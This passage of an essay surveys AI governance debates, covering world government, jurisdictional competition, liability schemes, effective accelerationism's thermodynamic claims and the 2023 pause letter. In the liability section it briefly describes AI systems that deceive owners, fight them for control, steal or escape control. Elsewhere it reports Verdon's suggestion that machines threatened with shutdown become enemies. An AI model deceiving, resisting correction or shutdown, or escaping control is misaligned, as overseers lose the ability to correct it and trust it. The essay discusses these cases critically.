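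Rules can also spread without gossip. A few countries usually develop a new technology first, and regulators elsewhere hesitate to depart from those countries' standards. Rules set in a large market can spread in a similar way. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) describes how California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric effectively became a national standard, which spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the United States.

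National policies have converged less than Hanson suggests. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany has closed all of its reactors. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in the spring of 2020, and in 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus, an experiment that Hanson had complained no country would allow. New Zealand began to sell tradable rights to radio frequencies around 1990, some sixty years after the rule this replaced. Its example was enough to lead many other governments, including the American one, to hold similar auctions.

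### A government without rivals

Hanson worries that a true world government would decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observed that large software systems become harder to change as their parts come to depend on one another, until their owners replace them with new ones. Legal codes become tangled in the same way, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. Rivals eventually replace a decaying firm or empire, but a world government would have no rivals.

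Hanson presents this as an open question. He also lists benefits of global governance, including freer trade, fewer wars and a way to deal with global warming, and asks whether a very simple government might avoid decay. His comparisons give mixed evidence. The Roman emperor Justinian had the empire's tangled laws simplified without a rival having to conquer it first, and firms do not seem more likely to die as they age.

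More recently Hanson has worried about a world government that works well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagined a world futarchy that aimed to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very good at blocking rivals while humanity slowly died out in comfort. A futarchy with a better long-term goal might instead take people to the stars. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggested that earlier societies stayed adaptable partly because their governments were too weak to suppress competition.

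This fear closely resembles the usual fear about AI, in which a very capable system pursues a slightly wrong goal and nobody can replace it. Hanson is much less worried about the AI version because he thinks most such dangers apply to all of humanity's descendants, not just AI. But someone who finds the futarchy story plausible has reason to take the AI story seriously too.

Hanson used the same reasoning to attack the "long reflection", the proposal that humanity, once safe, should postpone irreversible changes while it works out its values. Supporters have suggested that this period last anywhere from a few centuries to a million years. Hanson argued that small, ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that nobody can practically reverse, so preventing all such changes would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a plague. This is a strong objection to the long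 reflection but a weak one to existential security. Toby Ord, who supports both, guesses that security needs only a few binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

Two other writers think the worst outcome would be a worldwide tyranny. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states last only if each leader finds a loyal successor, and that while free countries exist, such a state has to expose possible successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. He therefore considered movement towards world government the great political danger. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, added that a world tyranny would face no foreign armies like those that destroyed Nazi Germany, and no outside example like that of the West, which helped to bring down communism in eastern Europe.

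Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, that makes the chance about 63 percent, not the 37 percent Somin gives, which is the chance that it stays democratic. Somin guesses that the chance of totalitarianism is far below 50 percent. Ord puts this century's existential risk at one in six. For someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, even a world government that removed all of that risk would be a mistake if its own chance of permanent tyranny were above 17 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Ord counts unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a risk-minimizer has to make this comparison too.

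The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, expressed this fear in religious terms. In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which newspapers reported from leaked recordings, he argued that the Antichrist would win power today by talking constantly about catastrophe. People frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world state that promised peace and safety but then halted science. Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of this type of figure. He accepts that technology could destroy civilization, but thinks a tyranny that claims to prevent this is at least as dangerous.

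The decades after 1945 are a fair test of Thiel's prediction, and they count against it. Albert Einstein and many others called for a world government to prevent nuclear war, but an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within a year. Governments later settled for narrower treaties on testing and the spread of weapons. In a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat also pointed out to Thiel that such a ruler might well use the military and surveillance technology Thiel has invested in.

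### How governments compete

Jurisdictional competition, or rivalry among governments with different rules, can improve those rules through comparison, exit and selection. After 1949 East and West Germans shared a language and a history but lived under different economic systems. West Germans became much richer, and everyone could see it. Roughly 3 million East Germans moved west before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The East German state lost its people's support and disappeared in 1990. Hayek expected good practices to spread in much the same way.

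Somin argues that people choose more carefully when they move than when they vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy, whereas a family's own choice decides which country it moves to. But a family can move only if another country will admit it. West Germany automatically gave East Germans citizenship, but few refugees can expect that.

The more governments there are deciding independently whether to allow a new kind of experiment, the more likely at least one is to allow it. If 20 countries each have a 10 percent chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single world government that is equally cautious. The higher chance makes people much better off if the experiment might lead to a vaccine that everyone can copy, but much less safe if it might release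 a virus that kills people everywhere.

Copying between countries weakens both effects. If all 20 follow the first to decide, the chance falls back to 10 percent. So if Hanson is right about the elite consensus, jurisdictional competition already protects people less than its defenders suppose, and a treaty on one dangerous technology would take away less of that protection.

### Divided Europe and unified China

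The main historical evidence for jurisdictional competition comes from before the Industrial Revolution. In *The European Miracle* (1981), the economic historian Eric Jones argued that Europe grew rich partly because no emperor ruled all of it. Mountains and seas separated several fertile regions, each able to support a state. A ruler who drove out skilled people strengthened his neighbours, as Louis XIV did when French Protestants took their trades to England, Prussia and the Netherlands. After the king of Portugal refused to pay for his voyage, Columbus could still ask the rulers of Spain. Chinese admirals had no other ruler to ask when their emperors ended the great naval expeditions in the fifteenth century.

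The historian Walter Scheidel extended the argument in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome had ruled most of Europe's people, and no later state did so for long, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. Scheidel concluded that Europe's failure to rebuild the empire made modern growth possible, because rival states, churches and cities left room for people whom any one of them would have suppressed.

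Critics offer other explanations for industrial growth. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that England then pulled ahead because it had convenient coal and access to land in the Americas. Political division also failed to produce industrial growth in many other times and places. India had many competing states in the eighteenth century, and Europe itself was divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. These cases are good evidence that division is not enough, but Scheidel claims only that it was necessary.

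The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks Europe benefited from combining political division with a shared intellectual culture. Scholars wrote to one another across borders, judged one another's work and could move if a ruler threatened them. If Mokyr is right, a consensus among educated people in many countries becomes harmful when no ruler will protect the people who reject it, whereas Hanson tends to assume that such a consensus is harmful in itself.

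Much of the competition in Europe also consisted of war. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands, and the survivors carried on. War between states with nuclear weapons would be too dangerous a way to select better institutions. Columbus's voyage is a mixed example too. He needed only one willing court to sponsor him, and the voyage brought European diseases to the Americas, whose peoples had no say in the decision.

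### Harm that crosses borders

Competition gives governments little reason to prevent harm to foreigners. Suppose 50 countries can each allow an industry that earns the country 10 but does harm worth 100, spread evenly over all 50. Each country bears only 2 of the harm from its own industry, so it gains 8 by allowing it. If all 50 do so, each earns 10 and suffers 100. Nobody can escape by moving, because the harm is the same everywhere. A country that bans the industry loses 10 and still suffers 98.

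Bostrom used such cases to argue for stronger global governance. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson replied that Bostrom should look as hard for unfamiliar dangers of governance as for unfamiliar benefits. He also said he had never seen data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, and he warned that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. The lack of data is a fair objection to the claim that this danger is already rising, but it is weak evidence about weapons nobody has made yet, because records of past attacks would not reflect them.

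Somin's reply is more practical. A few large powers produce most of the world's greenhouse gases and own most of its banks, so they can solve many global problems by agreement. Somin's best example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to limit CFCs. It worked in several ways:

- Its first members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they tightened the limits when scientists reported more damage. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996.
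- Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made exit expensive.
- Rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and gave them more time.
- The treaty allowed exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

Every country has since joined. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the news came out. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Countries achieved this without a world government, which is good evidence that they can agree on targeted risk reduction.

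Other agreements have done much worse than the Montreal Protocol. James Broughel, who helped estimate how many deaths regulation causes through lost income, looks to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for lessons about existential risk from AI. That treaty set binding limits only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and the world's emissions kept rising. Cost explains much of the difference between the two treaties. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and soon had substitutes to sell, while nearly every industry burned fossil fuels. A treaty on advanced AI would be harder than Montreal in this respect, because a country that gave up the most capable systems would have no substitute.

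### Objections to an AI regulator

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer (2023), then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called a global AI regulator unwise and unworkable. He argued that countries would not stop developing AI while their adversaries carried on, and that a worldwide ban or mass surveillance might create worse dangers, for instance by causing conflict between states or preventing life-saving inventions. He preferred constant communication between governments and developers, and "soft law", meaning informal norms and professional standards. He accepted stricter rules for some uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

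Thierer expects countries to reject common rules, while Hanson thinks they adopt them too readily. Both could be right about different technologies. Governments copy each other's rules on cloning, which offers no military advantage, but they may refuse to limit a technology that could decide a war. If they refuse to limit AI for this reason, a global AI regulator is unlikely to be created, and so is unlikely to become a tyranny. Thierer also advised the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. If every government took this advice, none could risk slowing down, and soft law would do little to restrain them.

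Several writers object to national regulators as well. The economist John Cochrane argued that officials failed to foresee the effects of earlier inventions, from the printing press to the internet, and would do no better with AI. He expected companies to capture the regulator and make it serve their interests, and he feared that rules on what AI systems may say would become censorship. Cochrane was mostly discussing threats to democracy and jobs, from which countries have often recovered. One reader agreed that governments would regulate AI badly but favoured an international pause, because it would require less technical skill from officials than detailed rules.

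Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, complained that politicians were proposing AI agencies and licences before anyone had established what the problem was. He called this "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase borrowed from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. But he thought existential risks deserved priority if the danger proved large enough, and would probably need more aggressive measures than ordinary risks. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asked whether a proposal targets the point where the risk arises or restricts AI in general. A rule for laboratories that make DNA to order, for example, could reduce the danger of an AI-designed virus without restricting AI.

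Maxwell Tabarrok, who had modelled Bostrom's urn, argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that politicians care mainly about their own country and their own term of office, so they are poor guardians against a global, long-term danger. A reader replied that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that asset prices make owners think ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm.

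The farm is a misleading comparison because its owner bears the whole loss. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can raise its value by 5 percent with a project that has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Its expected value becomes 0.99 × $1.05 trillion, or about $1.04 trillion, so its share price should rise. The price includes only shareholders' losses, although they might object to the project for other reasons. Tabarrok admitted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but doubted that governments would improve them.

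In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that regulation often fails but thought AI without any regulation would be more dangerous. He wanted companies to publish what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. He added that a pause would be harder for companies to capture than more complicated rules. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, replied that strong controls might lead to totalitarianism, or give AI safety work to governments that would do it worse than companies. This objection applies to handing AI over to the state, but hardly to a duty to publish information, which would make secret projects harder for both companies and governments.

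The lawyers in this debate trust courts more than regulators. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, published in a Harvard law journal in January 2026, describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church, for example, first praised the printing press and later tried to control it. Dickinson argues that such laws help established companies. When Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there because it could not afford to comply. Dickinson prefers the common law, the general rules on injury, fraud and contract that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot produces a damaging falsehood about somebody, for example, courts can apply existing defamation law.

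Judges act only after somebody has suffered harm, which is an advantage in defamation cases but would be too late to prevent a worldwide plague. Dickinson and Frazier partly concede this, and accept targeted, temporary statutes for new dangers that affect a whole system. They would include an expiry date, delay enforcement until officials had the necessary skills, and require a review of the results. These conditions address the fear that emergency rules never end, though legislators would have to renew a law against a permanent danger every few years.

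### Making developers pay

Hanson wanted a policy that would bring large benefits if AI is very dangerous and cost little if it is not. In *Foom Liability*, he considered an AI that rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Nobody could sue afterwards. But for every such disaster, Hanson expected many near misses, in which an AI tries to deceive or resist its owners and fails. If near misses were expensive, developers would try harder to prevent the real thing. He proposed strict liability, under which owners pay for harm even if they were careful, as people already do when they keep tigers or use dynamite. The damages would be

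*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners neglected to monitor it
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
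- it stole other people's property

Suppose *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2. An AI agent with a wide range of tasks deceives a bank and steals $1 million. Four of the eight signs are present, so the owner pays ($1 million + $10 million) × 2⁴, or $176 million. With all eight present, the owner would pay about $2.8 billion for the same theft. Yudkowsky, who usually thinks such measures are hopelessly weak, said this one might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

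In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed basing the extra damages on the disaster that might have happened. He imagined an AI that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million.

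This gives developers the right incentive only if every such risk leads to a lawsuit. If nine out of ten dangerous systems never cause a near miss, the developer of the tenth would have to pay $20 billion for each of the ten developers to face an expected bill of $2 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and hesitate to make them many times larger than the harm. Weil therefore wants legislators to change the rules in advance, whereas Dickinson advises leaving the matter to judges.

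The damages from extinction are too large for the method to work. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a developer who ran a one-in-a-million risk of causing them should pay $80 billion. At Weil's 0.2 percent, the bill would be $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. An essay in the magazine Noema explains that once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it might be.

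Weil and Hanson would both require insurance. A developer who could not find affordable insurance for a system could release it only if investors put up enough money instead. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but would relax the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. The requirement makes insurers a kind of licensing board, as Weil partly admits, but dynamists should prefer this to a single agency because a developer refused by one insurer can try another. However, insurers can go bankrupt too, so they have little reason to distinguish a disaster that would ruin them from one that would kill everybody.

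Liability is also hard to enforce across borders. A company might move to a country with weaker courts, and a government that runs its own AI project may not let anyone sue it. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, though he doubts they would sign it. So for the most dangerous systems, the economists' main alternative to global regulation would itself need an international agreement.

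## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism, from 2022

Hanson, Thierer and Weil disagree about which institutions would handle AI best, a question the founders of effective accelerationism try to answer with physics. They argue that life, intelligence and markets all come from one physical process, that this process favours civilizations that use more energy, and that people should help it along. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Guillaume Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. Two months later he and the pseudonymous bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the theory. Marc Andreessen drew on their ideas in his 2023 manifesto.

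### From energy to a duty

The *Notes* are a list of short points with few links between them. Put in order, they give this argument:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.
3. Life and evolution are results of this tendency, because things that copy themselves use up more energy.
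4. Intelligence continues the process on a shorter timescale, by helping living things to find resources.
5. Companies and states also compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the growth of civilization.
6. The process therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations.
7. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.
8. Central control suppresses the variety that adaptation needs, so governments should let markets find the uses of new technologies.

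A footnote credits the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In the 1990s Land wrote of a "technocapital singularity", in which markets and machines escape human control, and Jezos and bayeslord use the same phrase for the end point they want to hasten. But Land's essay *Meltdown* (1994) predicted that nothing human would survive the near future, whereas they promise growth and the spread of consciousness to the stars. They also base their case on thermodynamics, while Land drew mostly on French philosophy. Some of Land's older readers were unimpressed. *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by Xenogothic, a writer from that earlier scene, calls the new movement "a centrist accelerationism". The investor Garry Tan had just defended it as nonpartisan and described himself as a moderate Democrat.

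### How much heat a copy costs

The physics comes from Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laws that govern molecules work equally well forwards and backwards, yet nobody ever sees two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and its food. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks proved an exact relationship between heat and this one-way character. If a sequence of molecular events releases *Q* units of heat, measured relative to temperature, it is *e*^*Q* times as likely as the same sequence in reverse. (Jezos and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which runs three separate results together.)

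England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this relationship to anything that copies itself:

βΔ*q* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

- β is 1 divided by the temperature, in units of energy.
- Δ*q* is the average heat released into the surroundings when the replicator makes one copy.
- Δ*s* is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the replicator and its raw materials.
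- *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
- δ is the rate at which a new copy turns back into the materials it came from.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy that one copy produces. The more easily copying outpaces its own reversal, the higher the minimum.

England applied this to a small RNA molecule that doubles every hour and takes about four years to fall apart. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10, so the molecule can copy itself that fast. DNA lasts about 30 million years. Copying it by the same reaction at the same speed would require releasing at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction can supply. A fragile replicator can therefore have an advantage over a durable one.

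His main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide in 20 minutes. To estimate how unlikely the reverse of division is, he considered the chance that all the peptide bonds in a cell, the links that hold its proteins together, would break by themselves. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts roughly 600 years. This gave a minimum of about 42 units of heat per bond. A real bacterium releases about 220, less than six times the minimum.

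Other physicists have disagreed about how much this means. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the relationship differently and judged that it rested on serious physics. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argued that it places no useful limit on real organisms. England's δ is the rate at which a cell turns back into its exact ingredients, which would mean making sugar and oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Bacteria die in other ways, at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that death rate, the formula requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per division, while a real division produces about 330 billion.

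Kolchinsky also proved that nothing can both multiply and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. If copies often broke down into their ingredients unaided, the ingredients would also often assemble unaided, and new copies would not need a parent. This result is a strong objection to treating the inequality as a universal law of growth, though Kolchinsky accepts the general theory behind it.

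### Matter that adapts without copying itself

The *Notes* rely more on England's later idea, dissipative adaptation, which does not require replication. Nikolay Perunov, Robert Marsland and England developed it in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). It works roughly as follows:

1. An outside force, such as light or vibration, keeps pushing on a collection of particles.
2. The particles need energy to get from one arrangement to another. An arrangement that absorbs energy well from this particular force can change in ways that others cannot.
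3. The particles then release the energy as heat, which makes the change hard to undo.
4. Over time they tend to collect in arrangements that they reached by absorbing and releasing a lot of energy. The result can look as if somebody had designed it to suit the force.

In 2018, chemists in the Netherlands reported putting a bacterial protein into droplets and supplying it with a molecule that cells use as fuel. The protein formed fibres that grew and then split in two. This is good evidence that a flow of energy can sustain lifelike behaviour, but weak evidence about how life began, since the protein came from organisms that had already evolved.

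Matter can also adapt by avoiding energy. When England and other colleagues simulated networks of springs under repeated pushing, many settled into arrangements that absorbed unusually little energy. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports both kinds of behaviour. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", and *The world beyond physics* (2022) describes England's picture as elegant but leaves open whether real living systems behave that way.

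None of this supports the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that use more energy. The exponential in Crooks's theorem compares an event with its own reverse, and does not by itself compare two different futures. A forest fire releases a lot of heat and never runs backwards, but nobody can tell from this whether a particular forest will burn.

To compare the likelihood of two outcomes, a physicist also needs to know how likely the reverse of each is. Suppose outcome A releases 5 units of heat and outcome B releases 2. If their reverses are equally likely, A is *e*³, or about 20, times as likely as B. But if a high energy barrier makes A's reverse 1,000 times less likely than B's, then B is about 50 times as likely as A. Nobody knows the barriers for civilizations. The step from particles to capitalism is an analogy that England's results do not establish.

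### Why a tendency is not a duty

Even if the universe did favour larger civilizations, it would not follow that people should help to build them. David Hume observed in 1740 that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the problem with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that her death is the will of the universe, and who spends the whole visit telling her how her decaying body will return nitrogen to the soil.

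Jezos and bayeslord also change the goal partway through. The physics they cite concerns turning free energy into entropy, but they say civilization should turn free energy into "utility". Burning every coal seam on Earth would produce a great deal of entropy and hardly any utility.

An accelerationist could fill the gap by adding that a universe with more intelligence is better. That is a respectable moral view, but it needs a moral defence, and someone can reject it without being wrong about thermodynamics.

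Verdon answers that physics offers a better measure of progress than happiness does. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for Manifold, he complained that suffering is not an objective quantity, whereas the capture of free energy is. But being able to measure something objectively doesn't mean we should increase it. Body weight is also objectively measurable, and people have no duty to gain weight. Later in the interview he urged people not to cause "unnecessary suffering", which suggests that he still cares about suffering.

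### Direction without speed

Thermodynamics is also a poor basis for hurrying. The second law gives the direction of a change but not its speed. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, for example, diamond tends to turn into graphite, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

England's inequality has the same gap, because it limits only the ratio of copying to reversal. Compare two replicators:

| | Copies per hour | Reversals per hour | Minimum entropy per copy | Net growth per hour |
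|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 1 | ln 2, about 0.7 | 1 |
| Fast | 200 | 100 | ln 2, about 0.7 | 100 |

One grows 100 times as fast as the other with the same minimum heat release. England noted that the second law would allow *E. coli* to grow much faster without releasing more heat. He told MIT News that bacteria are unlikely to evolve to their most efficient possible growth rate because dividing is only one of many things they have to do.

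Someone who wanted civilization to capture as much energy as possible over its whole future would have reason to be careful. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a ten-year delay would barely reduce the total, while a catastrophe that ended all intelligence would stop energy capture for good. This goal therefore favors minimizing risk, except the risk of disasters in which machines outlive people.

### If progress is inevitable

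Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it, but he also warned against people who want to shut everything down. If those people are bound to fail, it is hard to see why anyone should oppose them. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that the movement subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". A critic quoted by Studio Dirt calls the idea of inevitability "kind of ahistorical". People do sometimes abandon technologies. Airlines, for example, gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003 after more than 25 years of service.

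Verdon can avoid the contradiction by saying that the long-run direction is fixed but people affect the timing and which civilizations take part. He said something close to this when he told Hsu that people can at least avoid shooting themselves in the foot. But on this reading, physics does not guarantee that human civilization will survive. If it can fail by stagnating, it can also fail by accident, and people have to estimate both risks.

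### What selection would favour

Selection for energy use need not produce anything that people value. By England's figures, a rapidly dividing bacterium gives off roughly 1,300 watts per kilogram, while a resting person gives off less than 1.5. England himself pointed out that a replicator can sometimes succeed by being simpler and less durable than its rivals.

More efficient use of energy has also harmed existing life. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that had evolved to split water with sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many organisms then alive. The oxygen later benefited animals, which evolved to use it, but not the microbes it had killed.

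Jezos and bayeslord expect selection to protect consciousness. They suggest that consciousness appears once an intelligence becomes complex enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones. They give no evidence for either claim. Companies compete successfully even though, as far as anyone knows, they have no experiences of their own. Selection also doesn't always favor the systems that use the most energy. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) argues that where other systems have already used up much of the available energy, the pressure is towards efficiency.

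### The argument without the physics

The *Notes* make a better case without the thermodynamics. People cannot predict how a complicated society will respond to a new technology, so many groups should try different things and copy whatever works. This is close to Hayek's and Postrel's view. Another footnote describes a possible archipelago of "network states", communities with different rules that compete for members, a form of jurisdictional competition.

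Jezos and bayeslord support the case for variety with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In the theorem's simplest form, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows at 1 percent a year and half at 3 percent. The faster half becomes a larger share of the whole, so average growth rises, at first by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the rates are 0 and 4 percent, the variance is four times as large, and average growth at first rises by 0.04 points a year.

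But selection also uses up variety. If half of an economy grows at 4 percent a year and the other half does not grow, the faster half makes up 98 percent of the economy after a century, and average growth then rises by only about 0.003 percentage points a year. Markets therefore need a constant supply of new competitors, which a dominant company may try to block. Fitness here also means only growth, so an industry that pollutes heavily can be very fit. The theorem also assumes that the losers only shrink, so it does not apply to an experiment that destroys everyone.

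Read this way, the argument counts against general stasis and against putting one authority in charge of AI, but it allows targeted risk reduction. The founders seem to agree, at least in principle. The New Atlantis reports that both have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering". Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) praises the movement as a framework that others can modify, as Vitalik Buterin did with defensive accelerationism. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, describes both e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, as a "thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's old impulses. That is fair to say of the thermodynamics, but the case for variety is much older than Silicon Valley and does not depend on who finds it convenient.

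### Does Verdon accept the replacement of humans?

Since 2022 Verdon has talked more about who controls AI. In Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), from December of that year, he discussed a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. He and Buterin discussed concentrated power and open-source software in a debate that the venture capital firm a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. He therefore wants AI to spread as widely as possible. Spreading AI helps against domination, but it would increase the danger from a small group if that group could use the same systems to design a plague.

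Verdon still argues from physics, but now partly in terms borrowed from the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this account, living systems last by predicting their surroundings well enough to avoid harmful surprises. Verdon says he wants civilization to last as long as possible, and wants to be impartial about what it consists of.

Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to people who don't care how impressive the machines are if humans disappear. He replied that evolution gave people this attachment to their own kind, and that they should step back and look at the whole. But evolution also explains why parents love their children, and few parents think this is a reason to love them less.

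Verdon hopes for a partnership in which AI helps people live longer and become more intelligent, and people care about the survival of machines. He does not call for machines to replace people, but he expects humans who stay as they are to become less fit and die out. He expects others to change their genes quickly or merge with machines, and some machines to have no connection with humans at all. He said he was at peace with all of these paths, so he accepts that humans in their present form may disappear, though he does not want a war to bring this about.

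Verdon thinks frightened people might cause such a war. Land's circle in the 1990s used the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself come true, and Verdon applies it to warnings about AI. He argues that if machines come to want to survive, threats to unplug them or bomb data centres will turn them into enemies. He also suggests that people who study dangerous viruses to prevent pandemics may accidentally cause one. The virus example is a good reason to restrict risky experiments, even those meant to improve safety, but not to stop discussing dangers, since warnings about CFCs helped to save the ozone layer.

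Partnerships in nature usually last only as long as both sides benefit. Bees and flowers need each other, but cave fish lost their eyes once they lived in the dark and no longer needed them. A partnership between people and much more capable machines would last only if the machines kept needing people or cared about them for some other reason. Alignment researchers are trying to make machines care about people.

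## Techno-optimist manifestos and their path into policy, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, ten months after Verdon announced effective accelerationism, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause part of their work. The best-known replies were two manifestos published that year by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). American federal policy later closely resembled the manifestos, but it is less clear how much of the resemblance is due to Andreessen's influence.

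### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for a government moratorium if developers would not agree. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no leading laboratory paused training.

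In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would apply only to the few companies able to train such models, and that systems already on the market could stay there. It suggested deciding which training runs to stop by how much computation they used.

The standard for resuming was much stricter. The signatories wanted rules that would make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which resembles the strong versions of the precautionary principle. They cited as precedent an international guideline that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is far easier to satisfy. Cars meet that standard, although nobody could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone.

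The institute's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had voluntarily halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume. Biotechnology then grew quickly. This is good evidence that a pause can end, but most of those biologists worked in universities on public grants, while the AI companies were competing for customers.

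### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen published his first reply on the a16z website in June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he was answering what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. In the essay, Andreessen considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last.

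He calls the fear of extinction a category error. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, he argues, whereas AI is code that people write, own and control, so it has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster has. But a chess program takes its opponent's pieces without wishing to, because its programmers set it to win. The usual worry about AI likewise requires only a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. The claim that people control AI also assumes the point in dispute. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs observed in notes on the essay that chatbots had already invented court decisions and insisted they were real, which nobody had designed them to do.

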